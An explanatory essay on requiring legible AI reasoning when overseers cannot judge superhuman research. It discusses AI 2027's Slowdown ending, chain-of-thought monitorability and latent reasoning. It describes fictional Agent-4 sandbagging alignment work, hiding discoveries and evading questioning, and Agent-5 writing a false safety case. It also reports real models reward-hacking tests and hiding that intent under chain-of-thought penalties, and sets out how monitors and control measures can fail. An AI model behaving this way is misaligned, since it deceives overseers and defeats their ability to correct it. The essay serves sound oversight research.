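# Legible reasoning requirements as a substitute for human research judgment

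## Why overseers who cannot judge research might ask for reasons

A legible reasoning requirement is a rule that an AI system must set out its reasoning in a form that people can read and check. AI safety researchers discuss such rules mainly for situations where an AI system does research better than its overseers, who can no longer tell from their own experience whether a plan is sensible or a result is sound. If the system has to give reasons, the overseers may be able to check them even if they could not judge the conclusion on their own.

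The systems concerned are language models, which are large neural networks trained first to predict the next word across roughly an internet's worth of text, and then to follow instructions. Companies increasingly run these models as agents that receive a goal, write and execute code, read the output and continue, sometimes for hours. Nobody programs their behaviour line by line. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, points out that developers cannot find out why a model did something by reading lines of code. They have to infer the reason from the model's behaviour, much of which is text.

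### What research judgment does

Research judgment is the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and which conclusions are worth believing. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "research taste" and distinguish it from research engineering, the skill of designing and implementing experiments. A system can be much better at one than the other. In their scenario, one AI system nearly matches the best human experts at engineering, but its taste is only that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of the company.

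The researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which hypotheses come quickly and implementation takes most of the time. This loop requires judgment at several points. Researchers have to choose a question and an affordable experiment that could answer it. Results are often ambiguous, so they have to decide whether a small improvement is real. They also have to decide when to stop, which may be the hardest call because an approach that has failed five times might work on the sixth. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, lists similar tasks that people there still do better than its models: choosing problems worth solving, deciding which findings to believe, and noticing when a line of work is leading nowhere.

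How long people will keep that advantage is now a practical question. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Anthropic's figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, its language model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. Anthropic found no area of the work at level 5, full autonomy.

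Both companies measured themselves, OpenAI by using an automated classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and Anthropic by drawing on Slack messages and other internal records. OpenAI's figures also suggest that humans were still steering the agents. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

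The nearest thing to an outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the nonprofit METR spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, mostly as an assistant to researchers who remain in control. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the estimate. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence on the subject as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary" company releases. AI does seem to be speeding up development, though the exact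 percentages are less trustworthy.

In an early attempt to measure judgment itself, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic picked these moments because the human had gone wrong, so the figures do not show that the models have better judgment than researchers in general. An overseer who must approve or refuse a plan also lacks the judge's knowledge of how the work turned out.

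### How a weaker overseer loses the thread

Suppose a team has a new recipe for the last stage of training a model. (Epoch AI cites deciding whether to scale up such a recipe as an example of a task that takes "taste".) On a small model, the new recipe raises a test score from 61 to 63. An AI system writes two proposals. One includes a chart of the gain and proposes running the new recipe at full scale immediately. The other proposes spending a week rerunning the old recipe first, because nobody tuned its settings as carefully.

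An experienced researcher would probably favour the week's delay. She has seen two-point gains vanish once the old method was tested fairly, and she knows that scores can vary by that much between identical runs. A less experienced overseer sees two fluent memos, the bolder of which has a number and a chart, and he can't tell from reading it that the number means little.

Suppose half of all proposals are good. If the experienced researcher approves nine in ten of the good ones and one in ten of the bad ones, 90% of the plans she approves are good. If her colleague approves nine in ten of both kinds, only 50% of the plans he approves are good, the same as if he had chosen at random. He can't notice this by rereading the plans he approved, since they all looked fine to him.

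The problem gets worse if the overseer's approval feeds back into training, because the system is then rewarded for whatever persuades him. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that training might instil, among other traits, a tendency to present results in the best possible light. Waiting for results helps only partly, because a full-scale run is expensive and the laboratory never learns what the rejected plan would have produced.

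### Checking in place of judging

The proposal to ask for reasons rests on the observation that a person who could not have found an argument may still be able to check it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 may take someone several minutes of trial and error, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes a single multiplication. The same check rules out a wrong answer, such as 81 and 99. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of courts, which societies ask to explain and support their decisions in clear written opinions as a way of building trust in the judicial system.

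In the training recipe example, the overseer would not approve a memo on its general impression. He would require the system to list the claims its recommendation depends on and point to the evidence for each: how many times each recipe ran, how much the scores varied between runs, and how many settings the team tried for each recipe. He could then check these numbers in the logs. If the new recipe had forty rounds of tuning and the old one had two, he could see that the comparison was unfair, even if he would never have thought to ask about tuning. The system would supply the research judgment about which facts matter, so the overseer would only need to follow an argument and look things up.

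All of this assumes that checking is easier than producing. Kirchner and colleagues call the claim that "discrimination is easier than generation" a hypothesis common to many methods of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. The factoring example shows only that the claim holds for factoring.

The experiments that Kirchner and colleagues review give mixed support to the idea that reasons help a less capable judge. Several tested debate, in which two sides argue for different answers before a judge. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that human debate did not make time-limited judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that models whose training rewarded only persuasiveness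 could still help less expert judges. But these experiments mainly used questions about a fictional story, and the justifications consisted mostly of verified quotations from it. The stronger side's advantage was access to information, whereas an overseer of superhuman research may have every document and still lack the ability to weigh them.

Some research claims also can't be checked easily. For example, almost the only conclusive way to test a claim that a line of work will produce useful results within two years is to do the work. Omissions are also hard to catch. A memo that leaves out the uneven tuning is just as easy to follow as one that includes it, and an overseer who checks every sentence will find them all true.

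Even where checking is easier, it may still take too long. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Even if its researchers did nothing but check the agents' work, they would have less than a third as much time as the agents spent on it. Anthropic expects the same problem in programming, where human review becomes the bottleneck once Claude generates code faster than people can read it.

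### Requirements on the thinking and on the product

"Show your reasoning" can mean two different things, and discussions of AI oversight often run them together.

A legible reasoning requirement can apply to the model's thinking. Current language models usually write a chain of thought, a text in which they work towards an answer before giving it. Researchers adopted the technique because it makes answers more accurate, but it also gives overseers something to read. The requirement is that the chain of thought be readable and faithful, meaning that the stated reasoning is what produced the answer. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* depends on an AI that does research and meets this requirement.

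The requirement can instead apply to the product, so that the answer must come with an argument a weaker judge can check, however the model reached that answer. Kirchner and colleagues take this approach, rewarding a model for correct answers that convince a weaker checker.

Ordinary training guarantees neither. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each final result by checking, for example, whether the answer matches the reference or the code passes its tests, and training strengthens whatever patterns led to high scores. The score doesn't depend on how the model reached the result. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model on grade-school mathematics with correctness as the only goal, it became highly accurate, but its solutions looked very different from human ones, and people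 with limited time found them hard to evaluate.

The same paper distinguishes explainability from legibility. It uses explainability to mean giving an account of how the model reasoned, whether well or badly. Legibility lets a reader verify that a solution is correct, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it", where the prover is the model that wrote the solution. The paper holds that a system can have either property without the other. They are easy to confuse partly because the same text can be both the solution and the account of the reasoning. In the paper's experiments, the judge reads the chain of thought as the solution, so a reader could easily mistake a result about checkable solutions for one about honest thinking.

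Factoring 8,051 shows how legible reasoning can differ from faithful reasoning. Suppose a model finds the factors in an answer file left in its working folder, then writes that 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Every step is correct and a schoolchild could follow it, so the text is legible, but it is unfaithful because the model copied the answer. Now suppose a model really does find the factors this way but records its work in symbols and abbreviations that it picked up in training and that no reader can decode. This text is faithful, because changing one symbol changes the answer, but it is useless as an explanation to a human.

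If the overseer only wants the factors, the unfaithful text does him no harm because he can check the answer by multiplying, though he might still want to know that the model opens answer files. The training recipe is harder to check. Suppose the system gives three true reasons for going to full scale at once, but it chose that plan because bold proposals had earned more reward during training. The overseer can verify each reason and still know little about whether the plan is good, because three true considerations do not prove that it is. Kirchner and colleagues argue that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. That is a reasonable priority for the mathematics problems they studied, which have known answers. A decision about what to investigate next often has no known answer yet, so whoever has to approve it has more cause to ask whether the stated reasons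 are the real ones.

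## How the AI 2027 Slowdown ending relies on a readable AI researcher

In the hopeful "Slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain has to find out whether an AI researcher's stated reasons are its real ones, when nobody on its staff can judge the research itself. Its competitors, including the Chinese company DeepCent, are three to nine months behind. "Slowdown" starts from the same point in October 2027 as the "Race" ending, which was written first and in which AI kills almost everyone. The story is detailed enough to show what people read at each step and what they have to take on trust, though it can't show that a method of oversight works.

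### How OpenBrain stops being able to follow its AIs

By early 2027 thousands of copies of a model called Agent-2 are working as researchers at OpenBrain. In March they find an efficient way for a model to feed its internal vectors back into itself instead of writing every intermediate thought as text. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese". It carries far more information per step than words do, and people can't read it. Agent-3, the first model to use it, still writes reports, but a researcher who wants to see its reasoning has to ask it for a summary or try to interpret the vectors with limited tools.

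In April the company tries to make Agent-3 honest. Before this training, the model sometimes invents data and uses the same statistical tricks as human scientists to make weak results look exciting. These incidents become rarer as training goes on, but the team can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. It passes the honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, where researchers can tell an honest answer from a dishonest one, but on more philosophical questions it still tells people what they want to hear.

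By June most of the human researchers have nothing useful to add, and some do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. The best researchers still help, because the AIs have trouble copying their research taste. Even so, the AIs often respond to a new idea with a report that they tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. According to an appendix, research would slow by an estimated 50% if the humans left altogether.

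Agent-4 arrives in September, and a single copy is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed. Agent-3 is supposed to supervise them, but Agent-4's latent reasoning is as hard for Agent-3 to understand as Agent-3's is for people. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself, and it deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it.

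Agent-3 notices that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if the noise were disrupting a deliberate effort to do badly. Probes, which detect patterns of internal activity linked to a topic, suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover at odd moments. Both signs could have innocent explanations, and AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" the company would not catch such scheming. In the story, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The vote is six to four in both endings, in favor of continuing in one and slowing down in the other.

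### Questioning the copies separately

Humans also ask Agent-4 for explanations in the Race ending, after weaker AIs flag some of its research as suspicious. Agent-4 claims that the work is too complicated for them, then gives needlessly confusing explanations. The alignment team grows more suspicious and writes more memos, which the company ignores. The requests achieve nothing because nobody has a way to penalize Agent-4 for a bad explanation.

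In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share. The half a million copies used to exchange thoughts directly, so they now have to write to each other in English on Slack, where weaker models can read everything. The alignment team looks for lies in these messages and uses them to train a lie detector. The team also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which increases OpenBrain's alignment expertise fivefold.

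The team then takes saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolates them, and asks each the same questions about its past research on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Even without contact, the versions all evade the questions in the same way, by saying that the techniques are too complicated for humans and describing them incomprehensibly. The questioners are experts in the field, so they ask about the details, and the versions contradict each other. With the help of the lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability and was hiding its discoveries to use them on its successor. OpenBrain's leaders shut Agent-4 down.

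Cross-questioning works for the same reason as police questioning suspects separately. Honest accounts agree because they describe the same events, but liars who can't confer would struggle to invent the same detailed story, though they could easily give the same short evasion. Questioners can therefore catch a lie without knowing the truth, which makes the method attractive to an overseer who can't judge the research directly.

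The questioning still depends on some human expertise. The questioners have to know which details to ask about, and in the story Agent-4's discoveries are "not completely beyond human understanding". If they had been, "too complicated" would have been an honest answer, and the follow-up questions might have revealed nothing. Contradictions also don't prove bad faith, since a language model can misremember or make up details without planning to deceive. Copies of one model share the same habits, so they might invent the same false details. In the story, the copies choose the same evasion but fill in different details, which is possible but works in the humans' favor.

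### From Safer-1 to Safer-4

After the shutdown, the alignment team argues over dozens of research agendas, and faithful chain of thought gets the most resources. To build Safer-1, the team makes the model think in English, as the models of 2025 did, and avoids training its thoughts to look nice, since that could teach it to hide bad intentions.

According to a footnote, Safer-1 starts from the same initial training on text as Agent-2 and has no latent reasoning or vector-based memory. The company adds paraphrasers, which reword the model's text so that any secret message hidden in the exact choice of words is likely to get lost. For large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out. AI 2027 suggests that an AI with superhuman research ability would probably need stronger measures than leaving its thoughts untrained, and assumes that researchers will have developed or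 at least explored some by 2027.

Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training environment is largely the same as Agent-4's and still encourages deception and power-seeking. The humans use it anyway because they can read its chain of thought and expect to notice any serious plotting quickly. They trust that the text contains all the thinking that matters. According to the same footnote, they also use Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, because people working alone could hardly keep up with AI research by then. The humans therefore have to trust that Agent-4, which has been lying to the company, left nothing harmful in the first readable model.

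By January 2028, hundreds of alignment researchers have joined the project. Using Safer-1 as a test bed, they train many models with different methods and read each one's thoughts to see which of the company's intended goals it learned. An appendix lists methods they might try, such as making it harder for a model to tell that it is in training, having AIs debate each other, or using 40% of the computing budget for alignment training instead of 1%. The method they settle on produces Safer-2, which they conclude is aligned. Safer-2 has a similar architecture to Safer-1 and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

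This conclusion requires more from the chain of thought than the decision about Safer-1 did. To control Safer-1, the humans only had to notice plots. Now they read the thoughts to certify that a model has good goals, after discarding many models that failed the same test. Suppose they try fifty training methods, of which two work, and reading the thoughts exposes 95% of the failures. The two good models pass, but so do two or three of the 48 bad ones, so a model that passes is slightly more likely to be bad than good. This can happen even if nobody trains the thoughts directly, because discarding every model whose thoughts look bad leaves only models whose thoughts look good, for whatever reason. The humans in the story have no estimate of how often their reading misses a problem.

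By February 2028, OpenBrain has Safer-3, which returns to an architecture like Agent-4's. People can no longer read the model's thoughts, but Safer-2 can. The humans read experiment reports and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe. They find the case good enough to let Safer-3 design a superintelligent successor. They now trust Safer-2 to be aligned, to understand Safer-3's thoughts, and to report them accurately.

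The same arrangement failed in September, when Agent-3 could not understand Agent-4. Safer-2 is a far more capable reader than Agent-3, and the humans have better reason to think it honest. But Safer-2 thinks in English and has to interpret a model that doesn't. The appendix says only that it "should be possible" to work out how to make Safer-3 both aligned and controlled.

In April 2028, Safer-4 is far more intelligent than the best humans in every field. Almost a million superhuman AI researchers work at forty times human speed. The technical staff watch their screens while the AIs tutor them at what AI 2027 calls "a maddeningly slow rate". The safety case seems sound, and the tests suggest that current methods would catch a hostile model, but AIs wrote most of both. The humans are divided. They know that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't find out until it is too late, and some beg for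 more time. The company carries on because its rival DeepCent is close behind.

At this point, people in the two endings have much the same documents, and someone who saw only the safety case could not tell which ending they were in. In the Race ending, a model called Agent-5 prepares a very convincing safety case that is subtly false. It includes an interpretability tool that gives correct results in every test and then wrongly shows the model's thoughts to be harmless. The Slowdown ending turns out well because people read the thoughts of the early models, and the credibility of every later decision depends on that reading.

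Humans' trust in the AIs can decline with each handover from one AI to the next. If they are 80% confident that Safer-2 is aligned, and each of the next two handovers has a 90% chance of preserving alignment, they should be only about 65% confident in Safer-4. After ten such handovers, their confidence would be 28%. AI 2027 predicts that each AI in the chain will be better aligned than the one before, in which case confidence need not fall this way, but by then only AIs would be able to tell whether that is happening.

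### What the readable model costs

The scenario measures research speed with a multiplier. If the multiplier is 20, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one month as it would in twenty months without AI. The table gives the multiplier at each stage. Safer-2's figure is inferred from the footnote that puts it level with the October version of Agent-4.

| Time in the scenario | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
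|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 4 (Agent-3) | not stated |
| June 2027 | 10 (Agent-3) | not stated |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 |
| September 2027 | 50 (Agent-4) | not stated |
| October 2027, before the rebuild | 70 (Agent-4) | not stated |
| October 2027, after the rebuild | 20 (Safer-1) | not stated |
| January 2028 | about 70 (Safer-2) | not stated |
| February 2028 | 200 (Safer-3) | 150 (DeepCent-1) |

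A month with Agent-4 brings almost six years of progress, and a month with Safer-1 brings one year and eight months, so OpenBrain loses fifty months of progress for each month it uses Safer-1 instead. These figures cover only algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress; the rest comes from more computing power. They also describe relative speed, so they don't mean that progress could continue at that rate for long. If human researchers would run out of discoveries in a field after ten years, Agent-4 would run out in less than two months.

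Readable reasoning also accounts for only part of the drop from 70 to 20. Safer-1 starts from an older model's initial training. AI 2027 gives the figure of 20 when Safer-1 has "just barely" reached it and is expected to improve with further training. Safer-2 regains the lost speed by January while still reasoning in readable text, so the effect of requiring readable reasoning in the story is better described as a delay of about three months.

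Even that leaves OpenBrain needing the US government's help to stay ahead of DeepCent. In September DeepCent is two months behind, and by December the two companies have AIs of similar ability. The President then uses an emergency law to shut down the projects of the five trailing American companies and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China takes against them, slow DeepCent by 25% and later by 40%. By February OpenBrain has a small lead again.

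Readable reasoning on one side does not remove the danger from a competitor that won't give up performance for it. DeepCent suspects that its own model is also misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It looks for an alignment method that barely reduces performance and can start quickly, picks one that seems convincing, and ends up with a misaligned superintelligence, DeepCent-2. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal, and the two AIs divide the resources of space. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. AI 2027 adds in a footnote that DeepCent-2 may have confessed its misalignment in euphemisms that only Safer-4 understands, so the humans would have to trust Safer-4's interpretation.

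AI 2027 argues that, because computing power for experiments is scarce, a multiplier above roughly 25 requires choosing experiments with substantially better research taste than the best human researchers have. Safer-1 falls just short of that level, so good researchers might still be able to argue with its choices. Safer-2 is well beyond it. People reading its chain of thought can look for signs of plotting, but its research judgment exceeds theirs. Nobody in the story uses the chain of thought to decide whether Safer-2's plans are good research. The company relies on the plans because it believes Safer-2 is honest and has seen how capable it is.

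### How optimistic the plan is

The authors wrote the Slowdown ending as their best guess at how people could stay in control from a bad starting point, with the help of luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", not as a recommendation. In an appendix, they say that it makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment and that they don't endorse many of the actions in it. They do think that slowing down is better than racing.

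There is room for more doubt than AI 2027 expresses. The humans get to question Agent-4 only because it is still in its data centre when the committee votes. Agent-4 would know that the company might shut it down, partly because a widely read scenario describes exactly that. It could prepare by copying itself elsewhere or by sabotaging the systems it protects, including the company's cybersecurity. AI 2027 argues in a footnote that an escape would probably be noticed and that Agent-4 does better by waiting to design its successor. The footnote concedes that this could be wrong, and waiting turns out badly for Agent-4 in the Slowdown ending.

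The plan also benefits from favourable politics. It requires leaders to give up their best model on contested evidence, with a competitor close behind. Leaders who are used to managing people might instead see Agent-4's behaviour as a supervision problem and ask for closer monitoring. The two-month lead also helps. If several companies were level, the first to rebuild its AI around readable thoughts would immediately fall behind, and governments might not step in to make up the loss.

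A model that reasons in text might also never become good enough for the plan, which needs Safer-2 to match Agent-4 without latent reasoning. One argument against this in October 2025 was based on METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half of the time. METR had put OpenAI's o3 at 92 minutes in April 2025, xAI's Grok 4 at 110 minutes in July and GPT-5 at 137 minutes in August, which looked like a slight slowdown in growth.

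The pessimistic argument assumed that an AI able to replace the best human programmers might need to complete month-long tasks, about 160 working hours, 80% of the time. A model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, tends to be about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so this AI would need a 50% horizon of around 800 hours. If reinforcement learning can lengthen the underlying language model's horizon by a factor of twenty at most, the model would need a 40-hour horizon before that training. GPT-4.5 had about 30 minutes. On the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, reaching 40 hours would take a training run more than 3,000 times larger than GPT-4.5's, which would require more text than exists. Text-based models would therefore stall, and superhuman AI programmers would need latent reasoning or some other new design.

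The argument was fragile even at the time. The trend is based on six models, and the 95% range for the required training run spans a factor of more than 100,000, and a run at the lower end might have been feasible. METR's 2026 figures weakened the argument further. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. Part of the jump since 2025 comes from a change in METR's set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes. But on the newer tasks the horizon still increased more than fourfold from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, so the slowdown did not last.

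This doesn't prove that text-based models will reach 800 hours. Sixteen hours is a fiftieth of that, or between five and six doublings short. At one doubling every four months, which is closer to more recent estimates, a model would reach 800 hours in early 2028. At METR's 89 days per doubling, it would do so in late summer 2027. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody can yet check whether the trend is holding. The comparison also supports the Slowdown plan only if the newest models still reason in text, as the leading models did in April 2025 according to AI 2027. The tasks are mostly software problems with clear success criteria, so they provide little evidence about research taste.

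AI 2027 says in an appendix on latent reasoning that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in "mostly-faithful English chains of thought". Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be more hopeful from the start, because nobody would have to give up a stronger model to get a readable one. The appendix also warns that even without latent reasoning, a model's thoughts could become hard to monitor if companies train it to think in an efficient artificial language or train its English thoughts to look nice.

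### Readable reasoning in Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a plan that it does recommend. *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise it, after an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development that allows time to solve alignment. This transparency concerns how countries and companies develop AI, and it doesn't by itself make a model's thoughts readable. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo considers Plan A the least bad option he knows of.

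Readable reasoning is a small part of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a personal account by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the 2027 scenario and contributed some text to the new one. He writes that once the two countries inspect each other's data centres and stop racing, there is "no reason to rush towards unreadable chains-of-thought", so people successfully monitor the models' reasoning. This removes the problem that nearly ruins OpenBrain, because a company that keeps its models readable no longer loses its lead when its competitors are under the same limits.

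The plan also relies less on reading AIs' thoughts than the Slowdown ending does. Its case for safety rests on control, which means keeping AIs from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the AIs run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to human monitors. A model that hid a plot from the people reading its thoughts would still have to get past the other barriers.

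Plan A then pauses for about ten years at AIs as capable as top human geniuses and uses them for alignment research. Safer-1 and Safer-2 do the same job in about three months. The longer pause gives people more time to check the work before they hand over to systems they can't follow. Alexander admits that Plan A has a bootstrapping problem, since the AIs doing the research may not be fully aligned themselves. He hopes that in the best case these AIs will replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove is aligned, so the final handover wouldn't depend on anyone reading its thoughts.

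## What keeps a model's reasoning in readable text

The Slowdown ending and Plan A both need AI systems that reason in text people can read. Leading models mostly do this now. They will continue to only if they can't do hard reasoning without writing it out, and if training doesn't reward them for writing reasoning that pleases its readers.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer adjusts each token's vector, using the previous layer's output for that token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model chooses the next token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

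Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information inside a transformer only travels upwards. The top layers' results can reach the bottom layers only if the model writes them down as tokens. The position paper has more than forty authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Suppose a 100-layer model must square a hundred-digit number, keep the middle hundred digits, square those, and so on for 500 rounds. Each round needs the result of the previous one, assuming there is no shortcut. Even if a single layer could do a whole round, the model would complete at most 100 rounds before it had to answer. A longer prompt wouldn't help, because extra tokens allow more work in parallel but no more steps in sequence. If the model writes down each result, it can start the next round at the first layer and use all 100 layers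 again. Over a 1,000-token chain of thought, a calculation can pass through as many as 100,000 layers in sequence.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what is written there. They call this the externalized reasoning property. Only the claim about working memory follows from the architecture. A model could in principle give words private meanings, so that people could read the text but not understand the reasoning. In practice, models write something close to ordinary language because they learned from enormous amounts of human text before being trained to reason.

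The property implies only that some of the reasoning will appear in the text, which might contain just the harmless part of a plan while the rest stays in the vectors. Models also write out a lot of reasoning that they don't need to write out. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to think out loud from the necessity to do so. Monitors can make use of the propensity, but it can change, for example if a model learns that someone is reading its reasoning or a developer starts penalizing long reasoning.

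Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's computers, probably require so much planning that some of it must appear in text, though they call this an open question. Judging an experiment may not require that much. The experienced researcher in the training recipe example might distrust a two-point gain as soon as she sees it and only then work out why. If a model judges research similarly, it could settle on a plan in a single pass through its layers, and its architecture would not force it to write down its real reasons.

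### How much a token can carry

A token of text can also carry much less information than a vector inside the model. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. A vector might contain 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, which is almost 4,000 times as much. This is why neuralese looks attractive to the fictional OpenBrain.

But this ratio compares capacities, and a channel can carry much less than its capacity. Tokens usually carry far less than 16.6 bits, because most words are predictable from what came before. If a reader is already 90% sure what the next word will be, seeing that word provides only about 0.15 bits. The gap is larger for the vector, because many of its numbers may carry the same information, and small changes in most of them may not affect what the model does next. A model also has to learn to use the extra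 capacity.

The comparison also overstates how much of a bottleneck text is. A transformer's upper layers can already use vectors from earlier tokens, so a lot of information moves forward without becoming words. Only information that goes from the top layer back to the bottom has to pass through a token. Researchers therefore have to build a wider channel to find out how much a model would gain from it.

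### Models that reason in vectors

In December 2024, Hao and colleagues described a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Their model used the vector from its top layer directly as the next input, instead of choosing a token at the end of each pass. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to do this by starting with written solutions and replacing more of the steps with vectors at each stage.

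The results were mixed. On puzzles that require a search through a web of logical relations, Coconut got 97% right, compared with 77.5% for the same model with a written chain of thought, and it needed about 14 steps per puzzle instead of 49. Hao and colleagues think the vectors helped because one vector can represent several possible next moves at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. But on grade-school mathematics Coconut scored about 34%, compared with 43% when the model wrote out its reasoning. Nobody could read Coconut's steps, and training was harder to speed up because each vector depends on the one before it.

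Geiping and colleagues (2025) instead built a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before choosing each token. It still writes ordinary text, but users can increase its computation without making the text longer. The model has 3.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. With more repetitions, its scores on reasoning tests improved, sometimes dramatically, until it was using about as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues (2025) examined the same model's internal computation during arithmetic and found little sign of intermediate steps that a person could interpret. Extra repetitions improved its results only slightly, and models that wrote out their steps did much better.

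The two designs weaken the need for text to different degrees. If the 100-layer model repeats its middle 80 layers eight times, it runs 20 + 8 × 80 = 660 layers before each token, enough for all 500 rounds of squaring. It would still have to write something down for a calculation of 5,000 rounds. A Coconut-style model could continue the calculation indefinitely without writing anything.

Greenblatt and colleagues (2026) want developers to report "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. Davies and Bearman (2026) describe this proposal in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They add that no developer has confirmed using latent reasoning in a leading model, but that competition could push companies towards it if it makes models cheaper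 or more capable.

### What happens when training punishes bad thoughts

Even a model that needs text to reason can learn to write misleading text, but outcome-based reinforcement learning gives it little reason to. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to the vectors inside the model, because training shapes both only through the answers they lead to. A model may therefore write down intentions that it would lose reward for showing in its answer. Researchers have caught models writing "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning.

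Baker and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, tested what happens when the thoughts do affect the reward. They were training a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o3-mini on programming tasks graded by automatic tests. The model found ways to pass without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Two tricks worked across many tasks. The model could make the program quit before the tests had run properly, or make the testing software skip them. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored the transcripts for these tricks. It caught 95% of them when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it could see only what the model did.

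The researchers then used the monitor in training, so that the model lost reward when its thoughts revealed an intention to cheat. With light pressure, the model cheated less and solved more tasks. With stronger pressure, it still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing about it, so the monitor lost much of its value.

To see how this can happen, suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 20% of the time, and passing earns one point. Cheating always passes, but the monitor deducts a point whenever the model's thoughts mention it. Cheating openly then earns nothing, an honest attempt earns 0.2 points on average, and cheating silently earns one point. A model that has only cheated openly will do better by becoming honest, which would explain the early improvement. Once it happens to cheat silently, training reinforces that instead.

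The monitor flags less cheating whether the model has stopped cheating or only stopped writing about it. The developers in this experiment could tell the difference because they had another way to check whether a program worked. An overseer of superhuman research would often have no such check. If the overseer rejected every plan whose chain of thought admitted to a weak comparison, and training used those verdicts as rewards, the model might learn to make better comparisons or to stop mentioning the weak ones.

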